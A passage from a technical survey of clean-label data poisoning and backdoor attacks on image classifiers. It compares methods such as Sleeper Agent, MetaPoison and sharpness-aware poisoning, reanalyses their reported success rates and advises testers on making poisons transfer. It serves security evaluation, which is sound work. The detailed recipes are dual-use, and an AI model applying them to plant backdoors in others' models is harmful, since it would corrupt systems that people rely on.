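With $q=0.25$, the cosine is 0.25 for one surrogate, 0.32 for two, 0.38 for four and 0.47 for 24. It cannot exceed 0.5, because the victim's own part remains unpredictable. The pattern resembles the levelling-off in MetaPoison, although real gradients are less regular.

A very flexible surrogate can have an irregular loss surface with many local optima, and an attack that settles in one of them may fail even against the same type of model trained on other data. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks crafted on simpler surrogates, whose loss surfaces vary less, usually transferred better. Averaging over an ensemble should smooth the loss surface in a similar way.

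This advice needs care when the attack has a single target and the network is deep, a combination Demontis and colleagues did not test. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of channels in ResNet-18 and found that gradient matching worked better on wider networks. But the surrogate and the victim had the same width in that experiment, so wider victims may simply have been easier to poison. That would agree with Demontis and colleagues' finding that complex models are more vulnerable.

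Simpler surrogates can still need long training. Geiping and colleagues varied how many epochs they trained the surrogate before crafting the poisons. In the easier of two settings, presumably ε = 16, about 20 epochs were enough. With ε = 8, success increased with longer training. Training a surrogate for longer takes little compute compared with using a larger ensemble, so a tester working with tight perturbation bounds has no good reason to cut training short.

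Checkpoints from a single training run are another source of surrogates that takes little extra compute, because ordinary training produces them anyway. Early checkpoints only add variety when the attack targets a finished model, but in poisoning they also represent stages of training that the victim will pass through. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and batch order, however, so they don't capture the variation between seeds. An attacker would need several runs, or MetaPoison's periodic resets, to cover both training stages and seeds.

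The surrogates described so far have learnt only from clean data, while the victim learns from data that contain the poisons. None of the choices above removes this mismatch, so Souri and colleagues also retrain their surrogates on the poisoned data during crafting.

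## Retraining the surrogates on the poisoned data during crafting

Let $\theta(0)$ be the weights after clean training and, as before, $\theta(\Delta)$ the weights after training on the poisons. With a fixed surrogate, gradient matching minimises $\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta(0))$, but the victim ends up near $\theta(\Delta)$, where it already classifies the poisons correctly. A perturbation that gave a large gradient in the intended direction at $\theta(0)$ may give a small gradient near $\theta(\Delta)$, or one that points in a different direction. This mismatch between surrogate and victim weakens the poisons, and it grows as they become more effective, because effective poisons push the victim further from the weights on which the attacker optimised them.

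Souri and colleagues suspected that poisons overfit in this way to the weights of a surrogate trained on clean data. They therefore pause crafting at intervals, retrain the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons included, and continue crafting with the new weights.

### The procedure and its schedule

Suppose the attacker wants CIFAR-10 victims to classify any dog as a cat once a patch of 8 × 8 pixels covers part of the picture. With a budget of 1%, 250 crafting steps and a retraining factor of $T=4$, Sleeper Agent runs as follows:

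1. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data for 40 epochs.
2. The attacker picks the 500 cat pictures with the largest training gradients at the surrogate's weights and adds a random perturbation to each.
3. The attacker pastes the patch onto dog pictures from the training set and computes the average gradient that would make the surrogate label them as cats. This is the adversarial gradient.
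4. For 50 steps, the attacker adjusts the cat pictures so that their own training gradient points the same way.
5. The attacker trains the surrogate for another 40 epochs on the whole training set, now including the altered cats.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 with the new weights, keeping the perturbations found so far. Retraining takes place after crafting steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the last 50 crafting steps finish the poisons.

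The attacker chooses the images only once, on the clean surrogate, even though an image with a large gradient on that surrogate may have a smaller one after retraining. No surrogate trains on the finished poisons, because the last surrogate trains on the poisons as they stand at step 200.

The published algorithm does not specify whether the attacker resets the network's weights before retraining it, and the training details don't settle the matter. Retraining lasts as long as the original training and apparently uses the same schedule. For a ResNet-18, that schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.1, high enough to move the weights a long way even without a reset. If the attacker does reset the weights, $T=4$ also exposes the poisons to five random starts instead of one, so part of any gain could come from that variety. Anyone who repeats the attack should record which version they ran.

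The printed schedule also doesn't always produce $T$ retrainings. It calls for retraining whenever the step number is a multiple of $\lfloor R/(T+1)\rfloor$, where $R$ is the total number of crafting steps, except at the final step. With $R=250$, this gives four retrainings for $T=4$, but three for $T=2$ and nine for $T=8$. The table shows the resulting schedule alongside the success rates that Souri and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 victims at ε = 16.

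| $T$ | Retraining after crafting step | Crafting steps left after the last retraining | Success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | – | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| 2 | 83, 166, 249 | 1 | 70.66% (± 6.66) |
| 4 | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50 | 85.27% (± 5.90) |
| 8 | 27, 54, … 243 (nine times) | 7 | 86.48% (± 6.26) |

For $T=2$ the rule requires a third retraining just before the final step, too late to benefit the poisons. The experiments may have followed a different schedule, since the paper describes $T=2$ on ImageNet as retraining at two evenly spaced intervals. Retraining after step $jR/(T+1)$, rounded to the nearest whole number, for $j=1,\dots,T$ avoids the extra retraining.

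### What alternating between poisons and weights achieves

Retraining brings the surrogate closer to the victim without solving the two-level problem. If the attacker wanted poisons that align well with the weights they themselves produce, the relevant derivative would be

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\,\mathcal{B}\big(\Delta,\theta(\Delta)\big)=\frac{\partial\mathcal{B}}{\partial\Delta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\Delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{B}}{\partial\theta}.$$

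The second term describes how changing the poisons alters the outcome of training, and computing it requires differentiating through the training run. Sleeper Agent uses only the first term and retrains the surrogate to update the weights at which it evaluates that term. This takes ordinary training time and no extra memory, but alternating between crafting and retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

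A one-dimensional model illustrates both possibilities. Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\Delta$, and after training on $\Delta$ the best perturbation for the next round is $a+r\Delta$. Starting from clean data ($\Delta=0$), a fixed surrogate gives $a$, one retraining gives $a+ra$, and further rounds approach $a/(1-r)$ if $|r|<1$. After $T$ retrainings, the distance to this limit is $|r|^{T+1}$ times the distance at the start. With $r=0.5$, 50% of the distance remains for $T=0$, 12.5% for $T=2$ and about 3% for $T=4$. If $r$ were below −1, each round would overshoot by more than the one before, and frequent retraining would do harm.

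In the convergent case, the model predicts that the first few retrainings bring most of the benefit. The measured success rate rose less from $T=0$ to $T=2$ (7 points) than from $T=2$ to $T=4$ (15 points), but each increase has a standard error of about 9 points, so the sweep is too noisy to show whether the gains start slowly or quickly.

### How much retraining helped

Success rose by 21.8 points from $T=0$ to $T=4$, with a standard error of 8.5 if the runs are independent. An increase of 2.6 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. From $T=4$ to $T=8$, success rose by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 8.6. Souri and colleagues chose $T=4$ because larger values take more computation without a considerable improvement. That is a reasonable way to limit computation, but the measurements do not show that the benefit levels off at $T=4$, since they are compatible with a further gain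 or a loss of well over 10 points.

Repeated measurements of the attack with $T=4$ also give a rough idea of the noise. The success rate was 85.11% in a second experiment with ResNet-18 and a 1% budget, and 82.05% in a third, which generated a new patch for every run.

Success rates also varied widely between runs. With $T=4$, most runs exceeded 95%, but the mean over 24 runs was 85%, so the rest must average about 75% or less. The standard error of 5.9 points implies a standard deviation of almost 30 points between runs. Souri and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the choice of classes, because in some classes a large object dominates the picture even with the patch on it. Retraining could have raised the average by making the attack work on a few class pairs where it had failed, or by improving all pairs a little. Success rates for each pair, with and without retraining, would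 show which.

On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, retraining with $T=2$ raised the success rate from 22.00% (± 5.65) to 44.00% (± 6.73), a difference of 2.5 standard errors. But crafting began with a network downloaded from a public library, whose training settings are unknown, while the retraining runs used the same 80-epoch procedure as the victims. The gain could therefore come from matching the victims' training settings, from training on the poisoned data, or from both. Retraining on clean data with the same procedure would have separated the two effects, but Souri and colleagues report no such control.

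Retraining also helped ensembles. Setting $T=4$ raised success from 64.70% to 87.40% with two ResNet-18 surrogates, and from 74.81% to 88.45% with four. The second gain, 13.6 points, is just under two standard errors. With retraining, however, ensemble size hardly mattered for victims with the same architecture. Success was 3.2 points higher with four surrogates than with one, and the standard error of that difference was 8.4.

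Retraining one surrogate four times takes five training runs in total, similar to the four needed for an ensemble of four fixed surrogates. Poisons succeeded 85% of the time with retraining and 75% with the ensemble. The 10-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that retraining works better. Retraining a single architecture also doesn't ensure that the poisons work on an unknown one, since poisons from a retrained ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on two other architectures.

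All these figures are for backdoors. In single-target gradient matching, a fixed surrogate already achieves around 90% success on ResNet-18 at ε = 16, so retraining has less room to improve the result. At ε = 8 the success rate is 45%, which leaves more room, so retraining is worth trying in tests with tight bounds.

### Retraining and the choice of images

Sleeper Agent differs from plain gradient matching in its choice of images as well as in its retraining. Souri and colleagues tested all four combinations on CIFAR-10:

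| | Random cat pictures, say | Pictures with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 33.95% (± 4.57) | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| Retraining | 59.42% (± 5.78) | 85.27% (± 5.90) |

Retraining added 25.5 points when the attacker picked images at random and 21.8 points when the attacker picked images with large gradients. The two gains differ by 3.7 points, with a standard error of 11, so there is no sign that either technique's benefit depends on the other. Picking images with large gradients helped about as much as retraining, adding 29.5 points without retraining and 25.9 with it. It also takes hardly any computing, so it is the better choice for a tester who can use only one of the two.

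The comparison depends on the scale used. Retraining removed 39% of the failures in the first column and 60% in the second, which would suggest that the techniques reinforce each other, but the errors are too large to be confident in either reading. The paper also reports that the two techniques together boost success by more than 250%, but 85.27% is about 2.5 times 33.95%, an increase of roughly 150%.

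### Alignment during the victim's training

If retraining works for the reason its designers give, it should keep the poisons' gradient closer to the adversarial gradient while a new victim trains. Souri and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients at each of 80 epochs, for one ResNet-18 trained on poisons made with both retraining and image selection and another trained on poisons made with neither. For a third network, trained on clean data, they replaced the poisons' gradient with that of unaltered images from the attacker's class. The poisons made with both steps gave far better alignment than those made with neither, consistent with their higher average success rate (85% against 34%).

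The curves support the idea that alignment and success go together. They cannot show how much retraining contributed, because the stronger poisons also used better images. Curves for each technique alone are missing, though they would have been easy to add. Geiping and colleagues measured the gradient of whole training batches, whereas these curves use only the poisons' gradient. This leaves out the clean images, whose gradient can still outweigh that of the poisons.

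### Retraining, advancing and restarting

Papers and software describe three procedures in similar terms, and test reports easily mix them up.

| Procedure | What the attacker renews | Data for training the stored surrogates | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Sleeper Agent) | Surrogate's weights, $T$ times | Training set with the current poisons | Match a victim that learns from poisons |
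| Advancing and resetting (MetaPoison) | Surrogates' weights, at every crafting step | Clean training set | Cover training stages and seeds |
| Restarts (Witches' Brew) | Perturbations | Clean training set, before crafting starts | Escape a poor solution on the same surrogate |

In MetaPoison, as Huang and colleagues designed it, the surrogates keep training throughout crafting, but only short-lived copies of them train on the poisons. This makes it the easiest attack to mistake for one that retrains its surrogates on poisoned data. The attack therefore measures the effect of introducing poisons at many different points in training, but it never starts from weights already trained on poisons for many epochs.

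Geiping and colleagues used eight restarts of 250 steps each, all with the same fixed weights, and kept the poisons with the lowest alignment loss. More restarts raised the success rate in their tests, but eight restarts don't replace even one retraining. The poisons are selected on the surrogate itself, so the selection can't separate those that will transfer from those that happen to suit that network unusually well.

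The papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. $T$ is the retraining factor in *Sleeper Agent*, the number of training epochs that the surrogates cover in *MetaPoison*, and the number of target images in *Witches' Brew*. $R$ is the number of crafting steps in *Sleeper Agent* and the number of restarts in *Witches' Brew*. A test report that gives "R = 8" without defining $R$ is therefore ambiguous.

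To separate the effect of poisoned data from that of new seeds, a tester could craft two sets of poisons, retraining the surrogates on the current poisoned data for one and on clean data for the other, at the same steps and from the same new starting weights. If the first set did better on new victims, that would show that training on the poisons matters. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from seeing more networks. None of the three papers reports this comparison. The closest is the four-surrogate ensemble, whose lower success rate weakly supports the view that poisoned data help.

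### Alternating updates in neighbouring fields

Researchers who alter images to protect them from unwanted training face the same mismatch. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues wanted to make personal pictures useless as training data. They trained a network on the perturbed pictures for a few steps, adjusted the perturbations to lower the network's training loss further, and repeated both steps until the network made few errors. A victim model trained on the resulting pictures learned so little from them that it performed badly on clean ones.

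For unlearnable examples, the network and the perturbations minimise the same loss, so updating either one helps the other. In targeted poisoning, the surrogate minimises its training loss while the attacker pursues a different goal, so retraining can undo part of the attacker's progress. Short alternating rounds that work well for unlearnable examples may therefore work less well for a backdoor.

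*Anti-DreamBooth*, by Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), offers a closer parallel. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of one person, and the protective perturbations are meant to spoil the fine-tuned generator's pictures. One version of the method optimises the perturbations on a fixed surrogate generator already fine-tuned on clean photographs. Another repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses the copy to adjust the perturbations, and then trains the surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs. This version generally protected the photographs better. *MetaCloak*, by Liu, Fan and colleagues (2024), returned to MetaPoison's approach of using a pool of surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning, and added random image transformations so that the protection would survive editing.

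The exact gradients that Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2025 remove the mismatch in another way. The attacker must complete a training run on the current poisons before every update, and the derivative includes the term that Sleeper Agent leaves out.

### Signs of too little or badly timed retraining

An implementation can run a much weaker attack than the paper describes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes Sleeper Agent but leaves retraining off by default. It also chooses images at random by default and, if the user enables retraining, trains the surrogate for only one epoch each time. These defaults are closer to the ablation's 34% configuration than to its 85% one. They also include eight restarts, so a default run can look thorough in the log even though the surrogate never changes.

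The default perturbation bound is looser than the one in the main experiments of Souri and colleagues. It is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, compared with their 16. The looser bound could raise the success rate to a respectable level and partly hide the effect of the missing retraining.

*Poisoning* (2022), the guide to poisoning tests on the Armory evaluation platform, lists Sleeper Agent and refers users to the Toolbox for details of attack settings. It warns that these settings may be spread over several sections of a configuration file. Readers of a test report can therefore learn little about retraining from the attack's name. The report needs to state how many times the surrogates were retrained, at which steps, for how many epochs each time and whether the weights were reset.

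If a tester runs the weak version against a defence that does nothing, about 34% of the patched images receive the attacker's label. If the tester then compares this with the published 85%, the defence appears to have lowered the success rate by 51 percentage points. The tester can avoid this error by training undefended victims on the same poisons. A low success rate on those victims shows that the attack itself is weak.

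Low success on undefended victims with the surrogate's architecture can also come from crafting with too few seeds. To find the cause, the tester can train a network on the poisoned data with the surrogate's own starting weights, batch order and random crops. If the attack still fails, a new seed cannot be the explanation, and the most likely cause is the change from clean to poisoned training data. If the attack succeeds there but fails from other starting weights, adding seeds is a better option than retraining. This check needs several targets or class pairs because individual results vary widely.

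The tester should be able to judge whether retraining was sufficient by logging the alignment loss of the same poisons just before and just after each retraining. A sharp rise means that the poisons had adapted to the old weights. If the rises shrink from one retraining to the next, the poisons are becoming less dependent on any particular set of weights. If the last rise is still large and the remaining crafting steps don't bring the loss back down, the attack needs more crafting, more retraining or both. If the loss doesn't rise at all, the poisons may be robust, or the retraining may have been too short to change the network.

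Each retrained surrogate can also serve as a provisional victim. If the attacker resets its weights first, it is a new network trained on the current poisons, on which the attacker has not yet optimised anything. Testing it on patched images before crafting resumes gives a success rate with almost no extra compute. With $T=4$, the attacker gets readings at steps 50, 100, 150 and 200. A success rate that is still rising at step 200 suggests that the attack stopped too early. The final test still needs separate victims, because one network per reading is a small sample and 40 epochs are only half of a victim's training. Without a reset, the readings will probably be too high, because the poisons were fitted to the same network's earlier weights.

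The timing of retraining matters because the crafting step size usually shrinks. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox cuts it to a tenth of its initial value after 100 steps, a hundredth after 150 and a thousandth after 200. If the attacker keeps these defaults and retrains at steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, only the first retraining is followed by full-sized steps. After the last, the poisons can barely change, however badly they fit the new weights, so the alignment loss would jump at step 200 and then stay almost flat. Raising the step size again after each retraining, or retraining earlier, would let the attacker adjust the poisons to the new weights. Retraining within the first few steps would waste computation, because the perturbations are still close to random noise and the surrogate learns little about the attack from them.

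## Cheaper substitutes for a larger ensemble

Ensembles and retraining both require the attacker to train more networks. An attacker with a single surrogate can instead randomly shift and flip the poisons during crafting, repeat the crafting and keep the best result, or optimise against a slightly altered copy of the surrogate.

### Augmenting the poisons during crafting

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their pictures, a practice called data augmentation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Geiping and colleagues, the victim adds a 4-pixel border to each 32 × 32 picture, cuts out a 32 × 32 window at a random position and mirrors the result half the time. The window has 81 possible positions, so each poison can appear in 162 versions, and an attacker who ignores augmentation optimises it for only one.

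Geiping and colleagues instead draw a new random version $a_i$ of each poison at every crafting step, which amounts to minimising the average alignment loss over all versions:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(a_i(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The attacker stores and projects the unshifted perturbation, so each update needs the gradient with respect to the unshifted pixels. Shifting, cropping, mirroring and resampling are all linear in the pixel values, so each $a_i$ acts as a matrix $A_i$. The chain rule gives the required gradient by multiplying the gradient at the altered picture by $A_i^{\top}$. Without this step, the attacker would apply the update for a mirrored picture the wrong way round.

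The resampling also removes very fine patterns. If a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 from one pixel to the next, shifting it by half a pixel averages neighbouring values and gives zero. Crafting with augmentation therefore tends to produce coarser patterns that survive small shifts.

With one ResNet-18 surrogate, augmenting the poisons during crafting raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% on victims trained with data augmentation. The gain of 59 points has a standard error of about 14, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

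Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates, which reached 78.75%. The paper's marking of whether the ensemble's victims used augmentation is doubtful. If they did, one surrogate with augmentation scored 12.5 points higher than the ensemble, with a standard error of 13, so the two performed about equally well. The 59-point gain does not depend on that marking.

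#### Does augmentation prevent overfitting or match the victim?

Augmentation during crafting could help by keeping the poisons from overfitting to the surrogate, as an ensemble does, or by making crafting resemble the victim's training. If it mainly prevented overfitting, it should also help against victims that do not augment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested poisons crafted with and without augmentation against victims trained with and without it. They gave the attacker ten photographs of a car and measured success on photographs of the same car from other angles, using CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ε = 16.

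Besides the usual alignment loss, they tried one that also takes account of the gradients' lengths. With $g_p$ for the average gradient of the poisons and $g_t$ for the adversarial gradient, it is

$$\|g_p-g_t\|^2\,\big(1-\cos(g_p,g_t)\big).$$

| Attacker augments | Victim augments | Direction only | Direction and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 90.13% |
| No | Yes | 38.76% | 62.88% |
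| Yes | No | 12.14% | 33.57% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 79.42% |

Against victims that did not augment, augmenting the poisons reduced success by 27 points with the first loss and by 46 with the second. This suggests that most of the benefit of augmenting comes from matching the victim. Averaging over many positions probably weakens the poisons at the one position that a non-augmenting victim uses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmenting the poisons, because the attack also retrains its surrogate four times, apparently with the same augmentation setting.

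Chen and colleagues' result only partly matches *Witches' Brew*, though they describe it as consistent. When the attacker did not augment, the victim's augmentation barely changed attack success under the direction-only loss (39.26% against 38.76%), whereas in *Witches' Brew* success fell from 100% to 32.5%. Chen and colleagues' success rate may have been low from the start because their attack targeted unseen views of a car, which is harder than targeting one known photograph.

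When the victim's augmentation is unknown, Chen and colleagues recommend crafting the poisons without augmentation. With the second loss, the lowest result in their table is 63% for an attacker who does this and 34% for one who augments. A tester who knows that the victim will augment should also augment when crafting. In Chen and colleagues' tests, augmenting the target photographs as well did not improve results on unseen views.

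### Restarts

Geiping and colleagues repeat the crafting from eight random starting perturbations, which takes eight times as much computation as crafting once but doesn't require training any more networks.

The attacker keeps the set with the lowest alignment loss on the surrogate, and a simple model shows how much of the improvement is likely to carry over to a victim. Suppose the alignment loss of a candidate set on any network is the sum of a part common to all networks, with variance $\sigma_c^2$ across restarts, and a part peculiar to that network, with variance $\sigma_o^2$. If both parts are normally distributed and the attacker picks the best of $R$ candidates by their average loss on $S$ surrogates, the expected improvement on a new victim is

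$$m_R\,\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_o^2/S}},$$

where $m_R$ is the expected maximum of $R$ standard normal variables, about 1.42 for $R=8$.

If $\sigma_o^2=3\sigma_c^2$, eight restarts with one surrogate lower the loss in the attacker's log by $2.85\,\sigma_c$, but the loss on a new victim by only $0.71\,\sigma_c$. Three quarters of the apparent improvement comes from selecting the candidate that scored best by chance. With eight surrogates, the victim's loss falls by $1.21\,\sigma_c$, because averaging removes much of the chance variation. This could explain the finding by Geiping and colleagues that larger ensembles benefit from more restarts.

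It also suggests that the attacker could do better by training one extra network, leaving it out of crafting, and selecting a set of poisons by the average loss on that network and the surrogate. In the example, this raises the improvement on a new victim from $0.71\,\sigma_c$ to $0.90\,\sigma_c$. The extra network takes one training run, but evaluating eight finished sets of poisons on it takes almost no time.

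The alignment loss also ignores the length of the poisons' gradient. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients, which takes length into account, success on ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%.

Restarts do not make up for too few crafting steps. Cutting the steps from 250 to 50 lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 40%, apparently with the usual eight restarts. Eight 50-step runs total 400 steps, more than one full run. A tester with little computing time should therefore finish one full run before adding restarts.

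### The sharpness-aware attack

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, propose to optimise the poisons for the victim on which they work worst. Their method, SAPA, starts from the set of all networks that fit the poisoned data well,

$$\Theta(\Delta)=\{\theta:\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\Delta)\le\tau\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta;\Delta)$ is the training loss on the poisoned dataset and $\tau$ is a small threshold. Different seeds lead to different members of this set. The ideal attacker would solve

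$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta(\Delta)}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

If the network in the set that is worst for the attacker still assigns the attacker's label to the target, all the others do too. An ensemble lowers the average loss over a few sampled networks, so it can leave some victims unaffected.

Nobody can search the whole set, so He and colleagues search a small ball around one trained network $\theta^*$:

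$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v).$$

They assume that networks this close to $\theta^*$ still fit the data. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low nearby. A loss is sharp at a point if a small change in the weights can raise it a lot.

#### One step to the worst nearby network

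Write $g=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$. For a small move $v$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\langle g,v\rangle.$$

Among all moves of length at most $\rho$, the inner product is largest when $v$ points along $g$, which gives

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The general formula in the paper appears to multiply by the gradient's length where it should divide. Checking that $\hat v$ has length $\rho$ would catch this error in an implementation. SAPA then runs gradient matching as before, but with $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)$ in place of $g$. It still takes the gradient of the poisons at $\theta^*$.

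A second expansion shows what changes. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss at $\theta^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}.$$

The component of $g$ along a direction in which the adversarial loss has curvature $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1+\rho\lambda/\|g\|$. The new goal therefore emphasises directions in which this loss curves upwards steeply, and the poisons push the victim harder along them. A small difference in weights along these directions could otherwise undo the attack.

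In SAPA's objective, $\theta^*$ results from training on the poisons, but the single-target attack simplifies this by fixing $\theta^*$ as a network trained on clean data. The attacker can then compute the shifted gradient once, before crafting begins. SAPA therefore adds almost no computation, but the worst-case network does not change as the poisons do. The backdoor version, which builds on Sleeper Agent, retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data at intervals and finds a new worst-case network each time.

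#### Success rates

He and colleagues used ResNet-18 for both surrogate and victim, with $\rho=0.05$. They report averages over 50 trials of ten random cases each. The last column below adds a standard error for the gain, assuming independent trials.

| Budget | ε | Gradient matching | With SAPA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% | 7.2 (± 4.9) |
| 1% | 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% | 13.0 (± 4.2) |
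| 1% | 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 6.4 (± 3.5) |
| 0.2% | 16 | 63.4% | 70.8% | 7.4 (± 4.7) |
| 0.2% | 8 | 26.8% | 31.5% | 4.7 (± 4.6) |
| 0.2% | 4 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 4.8 (± 3.2) |

Only the gain at ε = 8 with a 1% budget exceeds two standard errors. But all six gains are positive, and their average of 7 points is about four standard errors above zero, so SAPA very probably helps. Gradient matching has a lower success rate here than in *Witches' Brew* because the victims trained for 160 epochs instead of 40. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SAPA raised success from 62.1% to 86.8% at ε = 8 with a 1% budget.

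For CIFAR-10 backdoors with a 1% budget, success rose from 90.9% to 98.1% at ε = 16 and from 31.5% to 49.3% at ε = 8. The tighter bound again left more room for improvement, and its 18-point gain is about three standard errors.

#### Success and running time compared with ensembles

He and colleagues compared SAPA with ensembles and repeated initialisation in ordinary gradient matching and Sleeper Agent. SAPA with one surrogate did better than these attacks with few surrogates or initialisations, and about as well as larger and much slower versions. They also combined SAPA with both techniques:

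| Surrogates | Initialisations | Single target: success | Time | Backdoor: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 157 s | 97.1% | 4,031 s |
| 2 | 1 | 83.5% | 319 s | 98.2% | 8,130 s |
| 4 | 1 | 86.3% | 748 s | 98.9% | 16,254 s |
| 8 | 1 | 87.1% | 1,563 s | 100% | 30,889 s |
| 1 | 8 | 86.2% | 1,380 s | 99.3% | 32,460 s |

In the single-target attack, eight surrogates took ten times as long as one and raised success by 7 points. SAPA adds about as much to plain gradient matching and needs only one extra gradient. An ensemble still helps when SAPA is used, since success in the table kept rising with the number of surrogates.

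The 157 seconds probably exclude the time spent training the surrogate, which would make large ensembles slower than the table suggests. The meaning of "initialisation" is also unclear. The main text describes models with different starting weights, but the appendix uses a similar term for the restarts in gradient matching, so the last row may measure the benefit of either.

### What a small move in weight space can represent

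A ball of radius 0.05 around one surrogate contains no network trained from another seed. With common initialisation schemes, two random starts of a ResNet-18 lie roughly 50 to 120 units apart, at least a thousand times that radius.

Comparing distances is too harsh on SAPA, however, because SAPA moves the weights in the worst direction, while a new seed moves them in a direction unrelated to the attack. To first order, a random move of length $d$ in a model with $p$ weights typically changes the adversarial loss by about $d\,\|g\|/\sqrt{p}$, compared with $\rho\,\|g\|$ for the worst move of length $\rho$. With 11 million weights, a worst-case move of 0.05 therefore has the same first-order effect as a random move of about 166, which is at least the right order of magnitude for a change of seed. The approximation is unreliable over such distances, so the calculation makes the idea plausible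 but doesn't prove it.

The effect of the radius on success supports a local interpretation. Single-target success was 76.5% at $\rho=0.01$, 80.4% at 0.05, 82.1% at 0.1, 77.5% at 0.2 and 69.3% at 0.5, the last of which is lower than gradient matching achieved without SAPA. Success should not have fallen below that baseline if a larger ball simply covered more possible victims. It is more likely that the shifted weights no longer resemble a trained network, or that the one-step approximation breaks down. He et al. used 0.05, the default in sharpness-aware minimisation, and the slightly higher rate at 0.1 is within the noise.

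A control that moves the same distance in a random direction would help isolate the mechanism. If the worst direction matters, this control should have almost no effect. A tester could also check, over many targets, whether the adversarial loss at the worst nearby point predicts success on new seeds better than the loss at the surrogate itself. He et al. report neither test.

The argument has no such support for another architecture. A VGG11 has different layers and a different number of weights, so no change to a ResNet-18's weights, however large, can turn it into one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the local search does not explicitly cover other architectures, although they report gains there too. Smoother poisons may depend less on any one network, but only experiments can show whether they do, and a tester who expects an unknown architecture still needs surrogates with several different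 architectures.

### Later methods

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, apply the worst-case idea to recommender systems, where the attacker registers fake users to promote certain items. They explicitly target victim models whose structure differs from the surrogate's. In their motivating example, an existing attack raised the exposure of target films by 32% on the surrogate's model type, but by only 16–22% on three others. Their method trains the surrogate on the current fake profiles before every update, so the worst-case network does depend on the poisons.

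Their theoretical argument has a gap. The loss on the worst of all well-trained victims is an upper bound on the average loss, so lowering it should help in general. But they replace the worst of all victims with the worst point near the surrogate, and the loss at that point is not a bound for models with a different architecture. The case for transfer therefore depends on their experiments, in which the method improved transfer significantly on three datasets.

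Work on test-time attacks treats smoothness and variety among surrogates as separate properties. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack that finds a different worst-case change to the altered image for each of several surrogates, then adjusts the image so that it still fools them despite those changes. This attack seeks smoothness over pixels rather than weights, but poisoners could also combine smoothness with varied surrogates, as SAPA's rising success with more surrogates suggests.

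*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) uses the backdoor version of SAPA, with $\rho=0.05$ and a 1% budget, to test whether measures of sharpness can distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

Changing the matching loss is another option that takes little extra compute. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark with 100 cases and ε = 8, the loss by Chen and colleagues, which includes gradient length, reached 52% on ResNet-18 with one surrogate. Ordinary gradient matching reached 45% with one surrogate and 55% with four. Averaged over three victim architectures, the loss by Chen and colleagues reached 38% with one surrogate, compared with 33% for ordinary gradient matching with four.

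When Chen and colleagues added retraining to their attack on the same benchmark, success on ResNet-18 fell from 52% to 38%, a difference of two standard errors. More retraining had helped for unseen views of a physical object at ε = 16. They don't explain the contradiction. A tester who attacks a single image under a tight bound should therefore try the attack with and without retraining.

Backdoor attacks can work without a surrogate. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a trigger pattern from a formula based on an assumption about natural images, using no network or training data, so the pattern can't overfit to a surrogate. But because the pattern is fixed in advance, it has to compete with the genuine features of the attacker's class under the clean-label constraint. It also can't make a victim misclassify a specific unaltered photograph.

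## Measuring the loss of success on a different architecture

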